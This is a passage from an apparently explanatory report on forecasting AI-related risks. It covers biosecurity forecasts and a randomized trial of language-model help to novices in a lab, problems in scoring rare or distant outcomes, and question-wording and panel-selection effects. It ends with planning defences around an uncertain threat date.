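Most participants thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute then worked with SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit behind the test, and found that o3 had matched the team by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. It is less clear how comfortably o3 did so. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times, May 2026) described newer models scoring 55% to 61% as level with teams of top virologists, which suggests a higher bar than 43.8%, but the comparisons may have used different sets of questions.

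Most participants had probably not seen the scores that showed the trend. TIME reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 26.9% to 33.6% between its June and October 2024 versions. At that rate, the score would have reached 43.8% about six months later, in April 2025. Two scores from one developer are weak evidence for a projection, and the close fit is partly luck. But by late 2024 a model was already scoring well above the average virologist, and the test's results did not become public until the following April.

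The date mattered for the risk estimate too. Let q be the chance that AI would match the team by early 2026, and r the risk of an epidemic if it did not. Then

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

Since r can't be negative, q can be at most 0.3/1.5, or 20%. Anyone who held both median views must therefore have thought the test result was unlikely to come so soon, and should have raised their estimate of the risk fivefold once it came.

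### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that do well on such questions can help novices with real laboratory work. Their organisation, the non-profit Active Site, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory between June and August 2025.

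The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Everyone attempted five tasks without human guidance. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks, which together stood in for the work of making a virus. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

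Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

The Forecasting Research Institute had collected predictions before anyone knew the result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the answers of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives each group's median forecasts and the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

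| | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters' medians were the most accurate, followed by the biosecurity experts' and then the virologists', but the groups were so small that the differences were not statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the groups kept the same order in just over three-quarters of the samples.

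The virologists look better in the last column. Their two medians imply that language models would raise novices' success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double. The virologists may have been nearer the truth about how much AI helps. But they greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with or without it, perhaps because people who have done a job for years forget how hard it was to learn.

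### What nine successes can rule out

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so one or two lucky participants could have changed which group came out ahead. Even so, the trial is strong evidence against some of the forecasts. If novices with language models had a 27% chance of success, four or fewer of the 77 would have succeeded in about one in a million trials. With the superforecasters' 16%, a result that low would have occurred about 0.4% of the time. The 12% forecast for the internet group is much more consistent with the result, since five or fewer of the 76 people would have succeeded about 9% of the time at that rate.

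The trial is much weaker evidence about how the two groups compare. The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' ratio of 2.3. Hong and colleagues calculate that if language models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference.

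Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, but they chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main measure. The model estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and gave an 85.5% probability that they help at all. For the three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The benefit is most likely small, though no benefit is quite possible and a fivefold benefit is very unlikely.

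Data on partial progress point the same way. People with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The same people pass through the steps in order and an early lead tends to persist, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. In one core task, growing cells, 69% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and those with the models finished about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant across everyone in the trial, but it was significant among those who attended nearly every session.

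It is also unclear whether the trial overstates or understates how useful AI would be to an attacker. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials and simplified some of the work. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* adds that the virus in the trial cannot reproduce by itself and is generally considered easier to make than influenza. People who completed the core tasks had not shown that they could set up a laboratory, let alone make a weapon.

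Other features of the trial may have made the models look less useful. Participants could not study at home, had only four hours' training in using language models, and stopped after eight weeks. A patient attacker could take longer to learn and wait for better tools. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), notes that people may need time to learn to use a new model well, and that outside developers may take months to build tools that make it more useful.

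### Why the test and the laboratory disagreed

Unfamiliarity with current models explains the missed test date fairly well. It can't by itself explain why the trial forecasts were too high, since people who don't know how good the models are should expect too little help from them. But o3's test result had been public for months when the 77 forecasters answered, and some may have read it as evidence of how much models would help in the laboratory. AI Digest's respondents had made nearly the opposite mistake with their 30% forecast for OpenAI's biological risk rating, though the trial largely supports their doubts about how much AI helps non-experts.

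The usual explanation for the trial result is that text does not convey hands-on skill. A person can read that cells should look healthy and still not recognise a healthy cell. Some of the evidence supports this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, and a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in writing.

The results for individual tasks fit the explanation less well. Growing cells was supposed to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and language models seemed to help most with this task. They seemed to help least with a core task that required choosing the right genetic sequences and supplies, where 16% of people succeeded with the models and 18% without. Much of the difficulty lay in written information, which the models often got wrong.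 According to Hong and colleagues, people with language models submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

Joe Torres, another of the trial's researchers, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A trained biologist might have caught such mistakes. Participants with access to the models seem to have noticed eventually, since they became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping. Over the same period, participants without access became more convinced that the models would have helped them.

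The name "Virology Capabilities Test" is misleading. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a model called Beam, describes the test as a measure of virology knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. The experts who write the questions have already decided which details of each failed experiment matter, but a novice working in a lab would first have to notice those details.

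For example, 172 of the 279 questions in the version of the test that the Beam report describes require an image, which the test supplies. In the trial, 40% of the people with language models never uploaded an image. However, neither heavier use of the models nor uploading more images predicted success at growing cells. How well people asked, and whether they could judge the answers, may have mattered more than how often they asked.

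Another experiment shows the same loss without any laboratory work. The Hindustan Times reports that in research by the company Scale AI, novices scored 28% on the virology test with help from language models. That is better than the experts' 22%, but about half of what the latest models score alone. The novices may have used older models, which would explain part of the gap. A lack of hands-on skill can't explain it, because the novices only had to answer questions.

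Novices' difficulty in asking good questions and spotting bad answers therefore explains more of the evidence than their clumsiness at the bench, though both probably played a part. It may also connect the two forecasting errors. An expert who believes that only someone with years of laboratory experience can solve the problems on the test will expect AI to take a long time to match a top team. When AI does match one, the expert may conclude that it now has the equivalent of laboratory experience and can pass it on to beginners. This mistaken belief about what the test measures would produce a forecast date that is too late and then an overestimate of how much AI helps in practice. This is a conjecture, since neither survey asked people what they thought the test measured.

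The second error may also have a cause that has little to do with AI. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects found in social science studies. The trial's designers overestimated the effect too, even though they had consulted experts and run a pilot. One test result and one trial are not enough to determine how much of the second error was specific to language models.

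### How forecasters revised the risk

Before learning the trial's result, the 77 forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. The experts surveyed in early 2025 had also estimated 0.3%, for a slightly narrower event, and had said the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the virology test. AI had matched that team by the time the later group was asked, but the group's median was still 0.3%.

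Several things could explain this. The two groups were different samples of people, and the later one may have trusted the test less. The earlier group expected AI to reach this result after 2030, so they may have reasoned that AI that reached it by early 2026 would probably be ahead of schedule in other ways that raise the risk, and included those in their 1.5%. Safeguards may also have mattered. In a separate question about AI that enables half of non-experts to make influenza, the early-2025 experts put the risk at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

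Three months after their first forecasts, 65 of the 77 forecast again, knowing the trial's result and one another's predictions. Parry and colleagues report that 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

A small revision makes sense. The forecast was about 2028, when people will have better models than those of mid-2025. It also included accidental releases, which do not depend on novices using chatbots. Some forecasters may have changed their answers after seeing other people's, so the trial may not explain the whole change.

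The forecasters also said how they would react to other results. If a repeat in 2026 found that 25% of people succeeded with language models and only 5% without, their median risk would be 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. Oddly, the experts who answered in early 2025 had associated a higher risk with a test score (1.5%) than the later forecasters did with a fivefold improvement in actual laboratory work (0.7%). The earlier experts also gave the test score a slightly higher figure than AI that lets half of non-experts make influenza (1.25%). That small difference may mean nothing, but the test score was supposed to warn of this ability, so it should have been associated with a lower risk than the ability itself.

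*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* instead starts from whether people can succeed in practice. In its model, the estimated yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist rises from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points and also produces significant results in a study of attack planning. The report stresses that this estimate is highly uncertain.

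The trial does little to rule out an effect of that size. Adding ten percentage points to the internet group's 6.6% would make it 2.5 times as high. That ratio is inside the interval for the main result and only just outside the interval from the pooled analysis. The trial's tasks were also easier than making influenza. A planner who considers a ten-point increase dangerous therefore can't take much comfort from the finding of "no significant difference", even for the models of 2025.

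As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Active Site says it is committed to running more trials, and the post for METR proposes one every six months. The first trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work and cost $1.9 million. Developers released four new leading models while it was running, and the results came out six months after it ended.

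For a repeat in 2026, the median forecast was that 7% of people with language models would succeed, rising to 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, a range that only five successes would fall within in a group of 77 people. Forecasters who had expected 27% now agreed closely on a figure just above the latest result, which is risky when the models are improving quickly. A trial of the same size also could not reliably distinguish 7% from 11%. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling from 6.6%, Active Site would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as it had in 2025.

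## What goes wrong when experts judge an uncertain outcome?

The people who overestimated how well novices would do in a laboratory could learn of their mistake within months. Most forecasters of AI risk get no such correction, because the outcomes that worry governments most are decades away, too rare to count, or likely to leave people arguing about whether they happened.

### Three kinds of outcome that are hard to score

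Forecasters have less incentive to be accurate when the outcome is decades away. LEAP's panellists gave probabilities for a major AI-driven harm event by 2050, 24 years after they answered. If a forecaster discounts future money at 5% a year, a $100 prize paid in 2050 is worth $31 today, but a striking forecast brings attention immediately. Forecasters also can't learn from their errors, because they won't find out in time that, say, their 70% forecasts come true only 35% of the time. On questions about human extinction, a forecaster can collect a prize only if extinction doesn't happen, so the most profitable answer is always 0%.

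Scoring gives forecasters little reason to think carefully about rare events, even when the deadline is close. Biosecurity experts gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028. If 0.3% is right, a forecaster who answers 0% without thinking worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.003², or 0.000009, which is too little for any realistic prize to make her care.

Waiting for evidence doesn't help much either. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk at 0.3% and another at 0.03%. Each year without an epidemic favours the lower figure, but only by a factor of 0.9997/0.997, or about 1.0027. For the evidence to favour it by 20 to 1 would take

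ln 20 / ln(0.9997/0.997) ≈ 1,100 years

without an epidemic. A single epidemic would favour the higher figure by 10 to 1, which is useful to know but rather late. A forecaster can be well calibrated on ordinary questions and still be wrong by a factor of ten here without anybody being able to show it.

Some outcomes stay disputed after the date has passed. OpenAI decides whether its own model is Critical, and Anthropic produced the estimate that AI did 80–90% of the work in an espionage campaign. When a question depends on such a verdict, the sensible forecaster predicts the judge as well as the event:

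P(verdict is yes) = P(event) × P(yes, if it happened) + P(no event) × P(yes, if it did not)

One forecaster might give a 30% chance that a model will have some ability. She expects the developer to declare the ability 60% of the time if the model has it and 10% of the time if it doesn't, so her forecast of a declaration is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 25%. A second forecaster gives the ability a 10% chance but thinks the developer is more cautious and will declare it 70% of the time if the model has it and 20% of the time if it doesn't. His forecast is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2, which is also 25%. The two would get identical scores even though her estimate of the ability is three times his. A good record on such questions may therefore show skill at predicting what companies will declare rather than what models can do.

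One event can have all these problems. An AI-assisted epidemic in the 2040s would be distant and rare, and investigators might never agree on how much the AI had contributed.

### When the wording moves the answer

If people hold a definite belief about a probability, they should give roughly the same answer to two questions about the same event. AI Impacts' paired questions test this by asking about machines doing every *task* and every *occupation*. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) gives the 2023 date for occupations, which completes the series.

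| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the gap surprised the researchers who ran the surveys. They have suggested several causes. Only the question about tasks includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations follows several others about particular jobs, and thinking about a surgeon or a lorry driver may remind people of obstacles. Some respondents may also have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, though the question asks only what machines could do, so part of the gap may reflect a real difference between the two events. Quoting only one of the forecasts as expert opinion would hide how heavily the date depends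 on whether the question asks about tasks or occupations.

Dates also depend on which quantity the organiser fixes. AI Impacts asks some researchers for the year by which the chance reaches 50%, and others for the chance by a given year. Naming the year tends to produce later forecasts. A small inconsistency is enough to matter. Suppose a researcher says the chance will reach 50% in 20 years but, when asked for the chance within 20 years, says 30%. With a constant yearly chance, 30% in 20 years implies a median wait of

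20 × ln 0.5 / ln 0.7 = 39 years.

The researcher's timeline has nearly doubled, and no evidence about AI has changed.

The way a question is asked has its largest recorded effect on estimates for rare events. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample the odds of ten familiar events, from a coin landing tails to being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000), and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

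The follow-up changed the format and added examples at the same time, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. Percentages probably push answers up, because people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99 and "1%" already feels like "hardly ever". The examples may push answers down, because several of them are very unlikely. The lower figure isn't obviously better. Spread over the rest of the century, 1 in 15 million is a yearly risk of roughly 1 in a billion, while a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in a million. Most respondents probably had no number in mind before they saw the scale in the question.

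In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. Writing in a personal capacity, the employee expected a weaker effect among experts, most of whom had already considered the subject, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still change an estimate by a factor of 750. The institute had not yet tried the odds format on either group.

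The biosecurity forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% are low enough that the format may have influenced them. The ratio between them may be more trustworthy than either figure, since a format that raises one probably raises the other too.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

If an outcome won't be known in time to score forecasts, an organiser can score them against people's judgments instead, which is called intersubjective resolution. Those judgments might be a panel's later verdict or other forecasts made now. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends such measures for subjects where feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

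*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) develops one version, in which organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records, split them into independent teams, and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn bigger prizes. A forecaster who expects the other team to research the question thoroughly can't do much better than to do the same, because her best guess at the truth is also her best guess at their answer.

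Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who have to say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and who win only if they all match. They could all write zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Whichever answer they all give, none of them gains by changing it alone. But if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will always do the modelling, the others can win only by giving the careful answer too. This solution therefore depends on the organisers recruiting conscientious people, and on the other forecasters believing that they have.

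A mathematical model in the paper also shows what happens when a forecaster disagrees with the crowd. Suppose she cares about being right with weight α and about the prize with weight π, and loses the squared distance in each case. If q is her own estimate and m is what she expects the others to say, her best report is

f = (αq + πm) / (α + π).

If a forecaster believes a risk is 10%, expects a median of 2%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she reports (10 + 3 × 2)/4 = 4%. Karger and colleagues assume that everyone's information is unbiased, so that her belief matches the median she expects and the prize doesn't distort her report. That assumption is hardest to defend on the questions that most need the method. A specialist who thinks the rest of her field underestimates a risk has an incentive to report a lower probability than she believes.

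Private information creates a similar problem. Karger and colleagues argue that large teams will find almost everything. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. This reasoning works for an obscure newspaper article, but much less well for an unreleased model's test results or a classified intrusion, because the same rule keeps all 50 people out and their chances are no longer independent.

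The researchers tested the method on questions whose answers would become known. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a prize for accuracy, a prize for matching a panel of superforecasters, or a lottery unrelated to accuracy. The errors below are in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, and lower is better.

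| Group | People | Median error, central estimates | Median error, full ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prize for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prize for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters did as well on central estimates as people who tried to be right, and slightly worse on full ranges. Both groups beat the lottery group, so the method does motivate people to make an effort. But the superforecasters were themselves competing for accuracy on questions that would resolve within four weeks. On a question about 2100, the team being matched has no outcome to be scored against any time soon, and two teams could converge on the same mistake.

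Organisers can also use agreement to decide whom to trust. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes a study in which 175 people forecast 11 events in politics, economics and public health. Those whose forecasts were close to the group's consensus on some questions tended to be more accurate on others, with a correlation of 0.44. The measure was slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than at identifying the best. Its reliance on consensus is a serious limitation in AI forecasting, where the consensus has missed large jumps. Anyone who expected a score of 50% on the MATH benchmark in 2022 would have looked like a poor forecaster until the result came in.

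### The argument over LEAP's scenarios

For one of LEAP's most quoted findings, the Forecasting Research Institute gave experts scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to 2030. It asked them what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute's report and its public summary presented this expected share of panellists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

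Bouchard objected in November 2025 that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, a candidate everyone expects to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win. The panellists had forecast how many people would choose a scenario, and nobody had asked them how likely the scenario was.

A simple case shows when the two numbers agree. Suppose every panellist gives scenario A a 60% chance, and all of them will agree in 2030 on what happened. Then there is a 60% chance that everybody chooses A and a 40% chance that nobody does. The expected share is

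0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 0% = 60%,

which equals the probability. But the median share is 100%, because a unanimous vote for A is more likely than not. A panellist who reports the middle of her distribution, as LEAP's members do on many other questions, should answer 100%. If she thought A had a 40% chance, she should answer 0%.

The better answer depends on the scoring rule, because 60% minimises the expected squared error and 100% minimises the expected absolute error. The institute used squared error, so a panellist who understood the rule and expected a unanimous verdict would have reported her probability. A member of the institute's team defended the reading on roughly these grounds. He described it as an appeal to intersubjective resolution, which allows the institute to reward accuracy on a question that has no factual answer, and he agreed that the report should have made this clear.

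The defence fails if panellists expect to disagree, which they surely should. Suppose a panellist thinks 80% of her colleagues would choose "rapid" after rapid progress, and 15% would choose it even after something slower. An answer of 23% then corresponds to a probability p with

0.80p + 0.15(1 − p) = 0.23, so p = 12%.

With other assumptions, p could be nearer 23%, or above it. We can't tell from the published answers which assumptions people made or whether they understood the question. One forecaster on the panel admitted in the discussion that he had misread the question as asking for the chance that a scenario would win the most votes.

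By 2 December the institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the result correctly, but it doesn't show how likely the experts thought that scenario was. Their answers suggest that the average expert takes rapid progress seriously, but 23% is unsuitable as a probability in a calculation. Asking separately for the probability and the expected vote would have taken little effort and avoided most of this problem.

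Bouchard's original complaint was about anchoring, the tendency to give answers close to whatever figure or example comes first. Even in the slow scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots make coffee. Bouchard thought this was close to general intelligence, and argued that a list with no slower option would push people towards expecting fast progress. The institute's researcher replied that "best matching" also covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. He conceded that the report should have kept that phrase when it gave the results. Nobody knows whether the list influenced the answers, because everyone saw the same one. To measure the effect, the institute would need to give randomly chosen panellists a list with a slower option. It says it is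 testing framing effects within LEAP.

### Who answers, and what they have all read

A survey average describes only the people who replied. In an extreme case, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 who completed surveys before and after the event, the median estimate afterwards was a 70% chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. This is some evidence of what people who go to such events and stay to the end believe, but almost none of what people in general believe. The paper's title makes the setting clear, but a headline might not.

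Selection is harder to see in surveys of professionals. About 10% of those invited answered AI Impacts' 2024 survey. Suppose that in a survey with that response rate, 30% of respondents share a particular worry. The true figure for everyone invited could be anywhere from 3%, if no nonrespondents share it, to 93%, if they all do. Neither extreme is plausible, but ruling them out requires an assumption about the 90% who didn't reply, and the replies provide no evidence for one.

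A large panel can also contain much less information than its size suggests. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a group in which 19 forecasters rely on the same information and give the same answer, while a twentieth knows something different. The average counts the shared information 19 times. A standard formula measures the loss. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, and each is equally reliable, their average is as accurate as that of

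n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With the 339 experts in LEAP's first surveys and a correlation of 0.2, that is 339/68.6, or about five. (The 0.2 is only an illustration.) Inviting another thousand experts would hardly raise the number. AI forecasters have good reason to worry about this, since so many of them start from the same few charts. LEAP's median forecast for METR's time horizon in 2026 matched METR's older doubling time almost exactly.

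Commercial interest may bias experts' forecasts, but this is hard to demonstrate. An AI company's leaders may gain from predicting powerful systems, which attract investors, or from playing down dangerous ones, which attract regulators. A security firm sells more when its customers expect attacks. Leaders of AI companies have predicted faster progress than LEAP's median expert. Within LEAP, though, the Forecasting Research Institute found few differences between people from industry, economists, computer scientists and policy specialists. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. Executives may be less frank in public than staff are in a survey, or they may believe what they say. A planner can reasonably give less weight to an interested party's public forecast without knowing which explanation is right.

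Medians can hide disagreement, as the example of the five experts showed, and very small probabilities make this much worse. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* shows AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction within five years ranging from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. If 99 experts gave the lowest of those answers and one gave the highest, the median would be 1 in 100 billion and the mean about 1 in 1,000. A reader could not learn what the group thinks from either figure. The public's answers have a similar problem. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans about the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and reports that the most common answer was around 1% but the median was around 15%.

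### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether disagreement like this shrinks when people have time to hear each other's reasons. Over four months, it rewarded specialists and superforecasters for persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts. According to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, neither side materially changed the other's views. They disagreed most sharply about AI. The specialists' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

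The disagreement lasted through four months of hearing the other side's arguments, so ignorance of those arguments can't explain it. A more likely reason is that nothing happened during the tournament that bore on the question. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about whether very capable AI would escape human control, and neither would have to change their mind whatever the scores turned out to be. Neither side could claim more credibility from a better short-run record, since short-run accuracy had almost no relation to long-run views. Forecasters also faced no penalty for refusing to change their minds, because there was no prospect of a result before 2100.

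The tournament also ended a month before ChatGPT came out, so it can't show how the same people would argue now. Nor do superforecasters always give lower probabilities than experts. In LEAP's 2026 survey, they gave a slightly higher probability to a major AI-driven harm event, though that event was far less extreme than extinction.

The groups' failure to converge shouldn't count as a failure of the tournament. Publishing their separate estimates of 3% and 0.38% is more honest than publishing a compromise that neither group believes.

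### Do the remedies work?

Several remedies involve identifying the more reliable experts. Cooke's method, for example, weights experts by how well they answer seed questions, to which the analyst already knows the answers. Over many studies, Cooke and his collaborators have reported that weighted panels usually beat equally weighted ones. The decision analyst Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that much of this evidence tested the weights on the same questions used to set them. When he held some questions back, the advantage was much less clear. Later work by Cooke's group, which also held questions back, again favoured weighting. The method probably helps when the seed questions closely resemble the real ones.

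Atanasov and Himmelstein's review suggests that factual knowledge reveals little about forecasting skill, though it did not test Cooke's weights. In geopolitical tournaments, people who knew more about politics made slightly smaller errors, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.20. People who were overconfident on the knowledge tests made slightly larger errors, with a correlation of about 0.15. Past forecasting accuracy was a better guide, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75 in contests scored on probabilities. An organiser who has to choose would therefore do better to test experts with forecasts than with a quiz. But no test of normal size can check very small probabilities. If an expert gives a 0.1% chance to each of a thousand questions and those forecasts are accurate, only about one "yes" should be expected.

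Short-term proxies serve the same purpose, and the evidence for them is moderately encouraging. In Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, cited by Atanasov and Himmelstein, calibration on short-term questions correlated at 0.53 with calibration on long-term ones, so it accounted for about 28% of the variation between experts in long-term calibration. Those were political questions that resolved during the study, so the link may be weaker for an unprecedented event. A proxy event can also occur without the outcome it was supposed to signal, as happened with the virology test.

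A conditional tree breaks a distant outcome into nearer events, and experts estimate the risk on each branch. This can reveal where they disagree. If two experts both say that a successful AI attack on a defended network by 2028 would raise their estimate of later harm tenfold, they differ mainly about how likely the attack is, and by 2028 they will know whether it happened. But when an event occurs, experts may not revise their estimates as their own tree implies. The estimate that stayed at 0.3% after the virology result suggests this, although it came from a different panel.

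Trees are also easy to misread as evidence about causes. In an example from Karger and colleagues, a forecaster who believes that masks save lives may still predict more deaths in a world with a mask mandate, because governments impose mandates when many people are dying. Likewise, even if restricting AI models does not increase cybercrime, an expert could forecast higher losses in a world with restrictions, because a wave of attacks would make governments more likely to impose them. Karger and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if the policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same. They had two teams of a dozen strong forecasters use this form to rank responses to COVID-19, and judged that the resulting recommendations held up well in hindsight. However, no later event can settle such a question, so its organisers have to rely on reciprocal scoring.

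The easiest remedy is to publish forecasters' reasons, and LEAP collected 1.7 million words of them in its first three surveys. Readers can use them to see when two people who gave the same number were imagining different things. Reasons are also a little informative about accuracy. In two studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, forecasters who compared an event with similar past cases made smaller errors, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.32, and those who wrote more about the future did slightly worse.

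Granger Morgan, an engineer and policy scholar at Carnegie Mellon University who had run such studies for decades, argued in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014) that on some questions nobody has the kind of expertise that supports a prediction. He also warned that experts are usually overconfident. He advised against routinely averaging their answers when they disagree about how the world works, because an analyst may learn more by running the calculation separately for each view. For the tournament, that would mean working out what follows from 3% and from 0.38%, and seeing whether the decision changes.

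Morgan also worried that officials would treat elicitation as a cheap substitute for research. That concern applies strongly to AI hacking, where some of the uncertainty remains only because nobody has paid for the research that would remove it. Forecasters would probably learn more about how a model performs against a defended network from a few dozen runs on AISI's planned tests with active defences than from another expert survey.

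## How can defences be planned around an uncertain date?

Organisations have to decide when to start building a defence while experts still disagree about when the threat will arrive. A plan to finish by the median forecast date has a 50% chance of being late, even if the forecast is well calibrated. If the defence takes years to build and the threat arrives early, the organisation cannot make up the lost time.

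### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, described this problem for quantum computers, which may one day break much of the encryption in use today. According to his inequality, protection fails if

x + y > z

Here x is how long the information must stay secret, y is how long it takes to replace the encryption, and z is the time until a quantum computer can break it. Suppose a hospital needs five years to replace its encryption, and its records must stay secret for ten. An attacker can copy an encrypted record on the last day of the old system and store it, so that record must stay secret until year 15. If the quantum computer arrives in year 12, the attacker can read the record, even though the hospital replaced its encryption seven years earlier.

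An attacker in 2030 can't break into a network as it was in 2027, so for most AI-enabled intrusions x is zero and the planner only has to finish before the threat arrives. Equipment that nobody can update is an exception. If a manufacturer needs three years to design a safer industrial controller and the old model stays in service for 15 years after its sale, some customers will still depend on the old design 18 years from now.

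In practice, z is a probability distribution over dates, so the chance of failure is the probability that the threat arrives within x + y years.

### A hypothetical three-year project

In this invented example, forecasters give a threat a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 45% by the end of 2029 and 60% by the end of 2031. A company begins a three-year defence project at the end of 2026. The table's figures for 2028 and 2030 come from assuming that the probability rises evenly between the given dates.

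| Project starts | Defence ready | Chance that the threat arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | End of 2027 | 10% |
| End of 2025 | End of 2028 | 27.5% |
| End of 2026 | End of 2029 | 45% |
| End of 2027 | End of 2030 | 52.5% |

The median date is around the end of August 2030. The project is due to finish eight months before then, but it still has a 45% chance of finishing after the threat arrives. Starting a year earlier would have cut that chance to 27.5%. Waiting another year would raise it only to 52.5%, because the forecasters think the threat is much more likely to arrive in 2028 or 2029 than in 2030. How much a year changes the risk therefore depends on how the forecast spreads probability across the years, which the median doesn't show.

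The company could still get some of the benefit it would have gained by starting in 2025 if it protects its most important systems first. If those are ready by the end of 2027, they have a 10% risk of being late, even if the rest of the project takes until 2029.

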